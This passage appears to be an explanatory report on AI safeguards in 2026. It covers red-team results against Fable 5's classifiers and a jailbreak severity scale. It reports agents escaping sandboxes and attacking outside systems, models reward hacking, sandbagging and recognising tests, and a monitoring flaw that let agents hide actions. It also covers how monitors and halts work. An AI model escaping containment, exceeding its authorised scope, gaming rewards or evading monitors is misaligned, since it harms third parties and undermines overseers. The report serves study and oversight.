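| 1% | 10% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Testing layers one at a time helps show which one to repair. To learn what gets through, testers have to attack the whole system, or at least measure how much of what passes one layer is caught by the next. Several filters could miss the same attack because they all handle an unusual format badly or were trained on some of the same data.

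Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately from the other safeguards because bans would keep interrupting the testers. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. To find out how much time to add, it has another group try to get new accounts. If replacing an account takes three days, a tester who would have lost four accounts has 12 days added. This method avoids multiplying miss rates, but it assumes that an attacker responds to a ban by patiently opening another account.

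### From testing hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case has to connect such results to actual harm. Clymer and colleagues' example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who need at least two weeks for a serious attempt. The central idea is that safeguards cost these people time, and that some of them will give up. The expected harm in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

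Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many days people are willing to spend. Safeguards affect p. If getting past them takes E extra days, a person needs t + E days to reach the same chance of success as in t days with an unguarded model. The model's added risk is R with the guarded model minus R without the model.

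For example, suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 people a year attempt a project, and anyone who completes it has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The project involves asking a model 120 questions and takes 60 days if the model is unguarded. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per question, the project takes 120 days.

| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected disasters a year |
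|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 180 | 4% | 0.002 |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 40% | 0.020 |
| Guarded model | 120 | 10% | 0.005 |

The safeguards cut the risk the model adds by five sixths, from 0.018 expected disasters a year to 0.003. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the project again takes little more than 60 days, and nearly all of that reduction disappears.

The company therefore keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk is about to pass its limit. In one simulation with illustrative settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was quick enough.

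### How well do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of overstating the risk. In the example, however, nobody has good data on how many people try or how long they persist, and more red teaming would not provide it. If 20% of people, rather than 10%, would work for 120 days, the risk that the guarded model adds rises from 0.003 to 0.008.

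The model assumes that AI changes only how long the work takes. But an AI system might also spot a mistake that a novice would never have noticed, which would raise the novice's final chance of success however long the work takes. The model also assumes that attempts are independent and fixed in number, which is doubtful because a widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

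The example also assumes that attackers keep asking the same model the same questions. FAR.AI's results suggest that many would do better to switch to a competitor's model. If the risk "without the model" included those poorly guarded rivals, the problem of measuring risk relative to competitors would return.

A month's delay is too long for some cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a short time, and leave these for future work. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, so a company with such a model would need safeguards that hold from the start, or a way to cut off an attacker within hours.

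Other parts of the argument are dated. The 2025 example supports its claim that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use by citing evidence that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. It also assumes the model can't cause large-scale harm by itself. Astra, which could underperform undetected when testers told it to, would need new evidence on both points. The 2025 example also assumes the safeguards stay switched on, but Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors' conversations for about 11 months before the company noticed.

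The method is useful mostly because it exposes these assumptions. Critics have little to examine when a company says only that its red team found nothing, but a company that publishes a safety case has to say how long it thinks a novice would persist, and why.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can send requests and grade the answers, which is roughly what FAR.AI did. That is enough to show that a safeguard fails, but it is a poor way to confirm that one works, because an outsider can't see which layer blocked a request, how the company responds to flagged accounts, or whether the filters cover all traffic. For example, tests of Anthropic's public product would not have revealed the gap in filter coverage of its contractors' conversations.

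*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even invited outside evaluators frequently receive limited access, little information and too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers plenty of room to decline.

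*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for outside reviews, so that readers can tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear procedure for escalating serious problems. Working inside the company also lets them see sensitive material under tighter security than if the company sent it out. When the paper was written, the heads of some leading AI companies had recently committed to hosting such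 assessments.

The proposal focuses on the dangers of AI systems that a company uses internally. Under it, evaluators would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls and permissions that limit them, and the alignment of the models. Filters on the public product are not among these priorities, although evaluators could use the same access to check system logs and confirm that the filters were running. They would still depend on the company for that access and might hesitate to embarrass it. They could report a filter that was switched off, but someone with authority over the release would have to act.

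## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released behind classifiers?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that passed requests on dangerous subjects to a weaker model. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon had got past one of the safeguards, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with an improved classifier that also blocked more harmless coding work. It has since greatly reduced the number of harmless requests that its classifiers catch, but the announced reductions don't establish whether harmful requests now get through more often.

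### What the classifiers covered

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a restricted model with the same weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the release, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

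At launch, Anthropic named three subjects that would trigger a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). Users saw a notice each time. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one, so a chemist probably met them constantly, while a novelist might never have seen one.

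Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it made the new filter much broader because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

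Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically when a classifier blocked a request. Developers who used Fable through the API were only told that the request was blocked and why, unless they had set up a fallback. A program without one could therefore stop halfway through a job.

A fallback protects people only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. The table compares Mythos 5 without safeguards to Opus 4.8 on three of Anthropic's cyber tests.

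| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and use it at least to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Sending attackers to Opus 4.8 took away most of Claude Fable 5's help with developing a working exploit, but very little of its help with reproducing a known flaw.

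### What testers had found before the release

When nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of writing browser exploits. They took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so a classifier may need to monitor a long task for many turns before it detects an attack.

Several groups then tried to get past the safeguards.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
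|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks on Fable 5, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more on another technique | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak |
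| 10a Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Nearly all of the jailbreak attempts were on Opus 4.8, whose safeguards used the same classifier as Fable's but a different probe, trained on that model. Participants couldn't heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic acknowledges these limits in the system card.

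The UK institute's results were less reassuring. Within hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. They sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. The institute warned against using the time this took as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because its testers had spent much of it adapting their methods to this kind of task.

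Another outside partner had found that Fable answered none of its harmful single questions, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. That finding is compatible with the institute's because Anthropic could have prepared for known jailbreaks, while the institute's experts developed their own. The institute's test is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

The institute was still testing when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but never expected them to be unbreakable. It planned to detect misuse and fix weaknesses before anyone could exploit them widely. Releasing the model before testing finished made sense only if Anthropic could fix a weakness faster than attackers could use it.

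### The safeguard that users could not see

A fourth safeguard covered work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. In the original system card, which Willison quoted, Anthropic wrote that Fable would answer these requests itself instead of switching to another model, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of weights to change the model's behaviour.

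Anthropic was concerned that other developers would use Fable to build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations, which the measure targeted, used Fable about as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03/0.1), while the effect on most customers would have been negligible.

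The reaction was hostile, even among people who usually support Anthropic's caution. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the main objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that a company could secretly weaken a tool he relied on for research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought the policy would not slow the most advanced work and would give more power to the company doing it.

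Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Their work was probably outside the safeguard's stated scope, but they could not check. If Fable gave one of them a poor answer, the cause could be an ordinary mistake, a false positive or a deliberate restriction. People can work around a refusal they can see, but when restrictions are hidden, they have reason to doubt even the answers that the safeguard did not affect.

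Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. According to WIRED's report of the same title, the company also told the magazine that the safeguard was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own AI chips.

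Secrecy can make a safeguard harder to evade. Attackers can change a blocked request until one version gets through, but they may not realise that anything is wrong if they receive a plausible but weakened answer. But secrecy keeps honest users from reporting false positives, which makes the estimate of 0.03% hard for outsiders to check. If the same method were used in medicine, a doctor could act on an answer that the company had deliberately made worse. Anthropic kept its biology and cyber safeguards visible from the start.

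Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Requests about frontier AI development now fell back visibly to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that the new classifier would have to be broader and would catch more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models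 stayed available.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The firm describes the directive as the first known use of such powers in this way.

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

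Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all frontier model releases if governments applied the same standard to everyone.

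### How strong was the case for stopping access?

The government's position looks more reasonable given what officials knew at the time. In April, Anthropic had called this class of model too dangerous for general use. It released one in June, and its own document recorded that British testers had partly broken the cyber safeguards. Amazon's report arrived within days. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, mentions similar reports from several other companies, though Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

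Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what else their technique could obtain. The researchers had shown that a request the classifiers should have stopped could get through. Someone else might have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks, as the UK institute had extended its jailbreak in about two days. An official who waited for proof of serious harm could have acted too late, since a capable model can help with a cyberattack within hours.

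But the order was poorly suited to that danger. It distinguished users by nationality, so on its face an American criminal could have kept using Fable. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations defending critical software. They already had approved access to the cyber abilities that Fable's classifiers blocked, so a jailbreak of Fable was no obvious reason to cut them off.

The process was also weak. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had presented only verbal evidence. The company supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with transparent and fair procedures. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had information it didn't share. Still, a short demand to fix the flaw, backed by a threat to suspend access, would have addressed the same risk with much less disruption if Anthropic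 had acted quickly.

### The return, and the price of caution

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic had worked with the government on an improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers which still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, not to jailbreaks in general. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it omits the number of attempts and the success rate, which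 readers would need to judge it.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. These added to the false positives that Anthropic had accepted from the beginning. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

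To illustrate how a margin works with invented numbers, suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold.

| Threshold | Blocked out of 100 harmful requests | Blocked out of 100,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 200 |
| 40 | 97 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 99 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 stops seven more harmful requests but also blocks 800 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 20 stops only two more harmful requests and blocks another 4,000 harmless ones. A lower threshold also helps against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers the score of a harmful request from 80 to 50, the request gets past a threshold of 60 but not one of 40.

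However, a large margin makes the word "jailbreak" less informative, because someone can get past the classifier and obtain only something that was in the margin and was never dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classifies the Amazon technique and every other Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. On 12 June the company and the government had no agreed way to say which kind they were dealing with.

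### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic therefore proposed a common scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that its model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Low score | High score |
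|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

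The first two dimensions describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), the overall grades run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

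If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low for capability gain. Its other scores are harder to guess, and a technique that is easy to repeat could score high for weaponisation even if it unlocks little. A shared scale would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed, but trusting the score would still have required testing weaker models for comparison. Anthropic made that comparison on the day of the order and spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government. The proposal also left the developer to grade jailbreaks of its own model, despite its obvious interest in a low grade.

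Anthropic presented the detailed draft as its "current thinking" and asked for criticism. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company also explained how it sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. The Frontier Model Forum later used essentially the same four dimensions in its draft scale of November 2026, which was not yet an agreed standard.

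### Loosening the filters

Complaints about blocked requests began as soon as Fable came out. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards a little too trigger-happy. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

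The largest change came on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of what to block and what to allow, with much more detail on harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier.

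Fable could now explain a patient's laboratory results, discuss symptoms, help students with biology and give health workers more support with clinical tasks. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic planned to serve users in those fields through trusted access. The fallback model was now Opus 5, which was newer than the one blocked users got in June.

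Anthropic argues that the original filter let it release Fable sooner, rather than hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This is a good argument when applied to a programmer with no interest in biology. Biologists, however, had questions blocked for two months after the early release, although they could still use Opus 4.8 and were no worse off than before Fable existed.

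Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with changes to the cyber safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios describes the change more cautiously, as roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The two measures differ because interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives. If only heavy users of security tools saw the full 60%, the average reduction would be smaller.

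Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions among the improvements. This is probably the August change reported again. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that it released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

### Did more harmful requests get through?

A company can reduce false positives by raising the threshold or by building a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. In the invented example above, a classifier with a threshold of 20 blocks 5,000 harmless requests. An 85% cut would reduce that to 750. To achieve this by raising the threshold alone, the company would have to set it between 40 and 60, and the classifier would miss between three and ten of every 100 harmful requests instead of one. A more accurate classifier could make the same cut without missing more harmful requests.

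Anthropic presents the August update as a better classifier, saying the retrained version distinguishes more finely between harmless and dual-use questions and "would still generally trigger" for harmful content. But the announcement doesn't give the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change, and "generally" could describe a classifier that misses one in 1,000 or one in 20. The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 doesn't show how many cyberattack requests were missed either, since it counts only what the filters stopped.

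FAR.AI tested Fable in June and July and found that it blocked every plain request for dangerous biological help. Those tests did not cover the classifier that replaced the original one in August.

The loss of protection, if any, was probably small. Most of the newly permitted questions, such as those about symptoms, were far from anything useful for a weapon, and the most sensitive subjects remained blocked. Having fewer false alarms also makes each remaining flag more likely to be a real attempt at misuse. If one biology flag in 1,000 had been real, removing 85% of the false ones would raise the share to about one in 150, making suspicious accounts easier to spot.

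The greater risk comes from requests disguised as ordinary medicine or teaching. The original filter blocked many of these because they mentioned biology, so the attacker's cover story hardly mattered, whereas the new one has to detect that the story is false. Anthropic could measure the difference by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing how many each missed. The set would have to stay fixed because the new constitution also changed what counts as harmful. A miss rate calculated under the new rules would leave out anything Anthropic had decided to allow.

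## What restrains a model inside the company, and what can stop its release?

Filters, identity checks and account bans restrain customers, so they don't help when a model does harm before release, while its developer is training it, testing it or letting employees use it. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when models in a test attacked another company's systems. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted parts of their work several times during the year, mostly by choice, and decided for themselves when to resume.

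### Harm without a customer

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also reported models escaping during internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations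 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Models often have fewer restraints before release than after. Capability testers often use versions that don't refuse requests, and a model still in training may not yet have learned what to refuse. Employees may also give a model access to source code and internal systems that customers can't reach. Some models are never released. Anthropic's staff make heavy use of one known as Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it.

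Training can make a model more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in practice environments and earns a reward for success. Sometimes it finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attack internal and outside systems, and alter its own reward.

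Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved similarly, according to a Japanese news report, ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). The experiment used only flawed environments, so it probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. But when Anthropic reviewed the environments it was actually using, it found reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them.

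### OpenAI's three stages

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI describes three stages for a model, with a safety review before it moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, customers use it too.

OpenAI uses four layers of protection at every stage: it trains the model to behave as intended (alignment), confines it in sandboxes, blocks dangerous actions, and monitors what it does so that people can step in. The company relies on some layers more than others depending on the stage. During training, it does not yet trust alignment, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. When employees use a model, they may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's chat system and code, so sandboxes offer less protection, and alignment and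 blocking become more important.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models with the whole cluster cut off from the internet. It runs the models with few privileges on virtual machines, which separate them from the underlying computers. In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs. It now monitors all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Small classifiers check the activations at every token, much as probes do on customer traffic, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

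The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity, which is a sensible default. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so by its own targets up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the work. After the order, a central control cuts off the models' output within 35 seconds, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, so nearly all of the possible delay comes from investigation and human judgement.

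OpenAI tested the system on the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI already knew how that incident had unfolded when it improved the system, so the result is stronger evidence that the system would catch a repeat than that it would catch an unfamiliar attack.

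A real incident in September was a better test. A configuration error let a model in training reach the internet, but the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During its September halt, they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses and wrong settings in its own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though there might still be a route that takes more skill.

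In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, The Straits Times reports.

### Anthropic's argument

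OpenAI's post describes procedures, while Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the remaining risk is low. Its central claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If the company is wrong, the report rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if the hidden misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is pervasive.

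Anthropic's case therefore depends more on having judged its models correctly than on being able to contain one it has misjudged. OpenAI relies more on containment, at least during training. But their practical measures overlap a good deal. Anthropic also reviews models before staff use them, runs training and tests in sandboxes, uses classifiers to block some actions, and reviews proposed changes to its code. Some of its monitoring happens after the model has acted, which can expose a long-running problem but can't prevent a sudden one.

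Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more often, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe. If a model behaved well only when it expected to be watched, Anthropic's assessment would be too favourable.

Anthropic has since strengthened the safeguards around its tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases, after mistakes in an outside tester's setup gave them internet access. The models had been told they had no such access, and a fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on one layer of defence, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after the Hugging Face incident. According to ITmedia, a classifier now blocks suspicious tool calls during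 evaluations before they run, ends the task and notifies a person. This is faster than alerting a team and waiting for its decision, but a false alarm will sometimes ruin a legitimate test.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the Risk Report for METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing. A review based only on the report can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish whether the monitors work as described.

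### The halts of 2026

The table lists the main halts at the two companies, in the order in which they began or became public.

| Date | What stopped | Trigger | How long | What had to happen before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: changes to its RL environments | Reward hacking | About a month | A full review of environments and rewards |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: staff use of a model built for long tasks | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Limited use was back by 20 July | New tests and better safeguards |
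| July | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Hugging Face incident | Weeks, ending at different times | Separate clearance for each kind of work |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on GPT-6 Astra below the new security standard | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Much of it was still stopped on 18 August | A move to more secure environments |
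| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and Astra's early results | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence of alignment |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks | Anthropic strengthened sandboxes, monitoring and rules for testers |
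| 20 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs, plus better monitoring and shutdown controls |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

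OpenAI ended its September halt by resuming training on 1 October, and announced the restart on 23 October. Press accounts differ about the reason for the halt. OpenAI cites the model that reached the internet on 20 September, while the Russian outlet The Insider also mentions reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. The agents had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

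The account of what led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters summarised. OpenAI still developed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Daybreak Red organisations could use by late November.

The earlier halt of the long-task model shows that ordinary use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) recounts that the same persistence had helped the model disprove a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI couldn't train the persistence away without losing what made the model useful, so it used the failures to build new tests.

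Some corrections did not require a halt. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of that training.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the August halt was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety. Smaller training runs continued. The halts lasted days or weeks, and most ended after the company had repaired its systems. Repairing a network setting blocks one way out, but it doesn't change a model's tendency to look for others. OpenAI set a stricter condition for its largest run, requiring evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its surroundings.

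### What binds a company to halt?

Many developers once promised to halt under stated conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company commitments to stop developing a model if worrying capabilities appear before suitable safeguards are ready. OpenAI still has such a rule for models that reach its Critical threshold.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer halt if it also lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading developers are often only months apart, so this exception could apply much of the time.

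A serious argument for such an exception is that if the most careful company stops while others continue, the most capable models may come from developers with weaker safeguards, and the careful company loses influence over the field. But every developer close behind its rivals can make the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody halts. Anthropic's halts later in the year show that it was still willing to stop particular work without the old promise, but not whether it would give up a whole generation of models while a rival continued.

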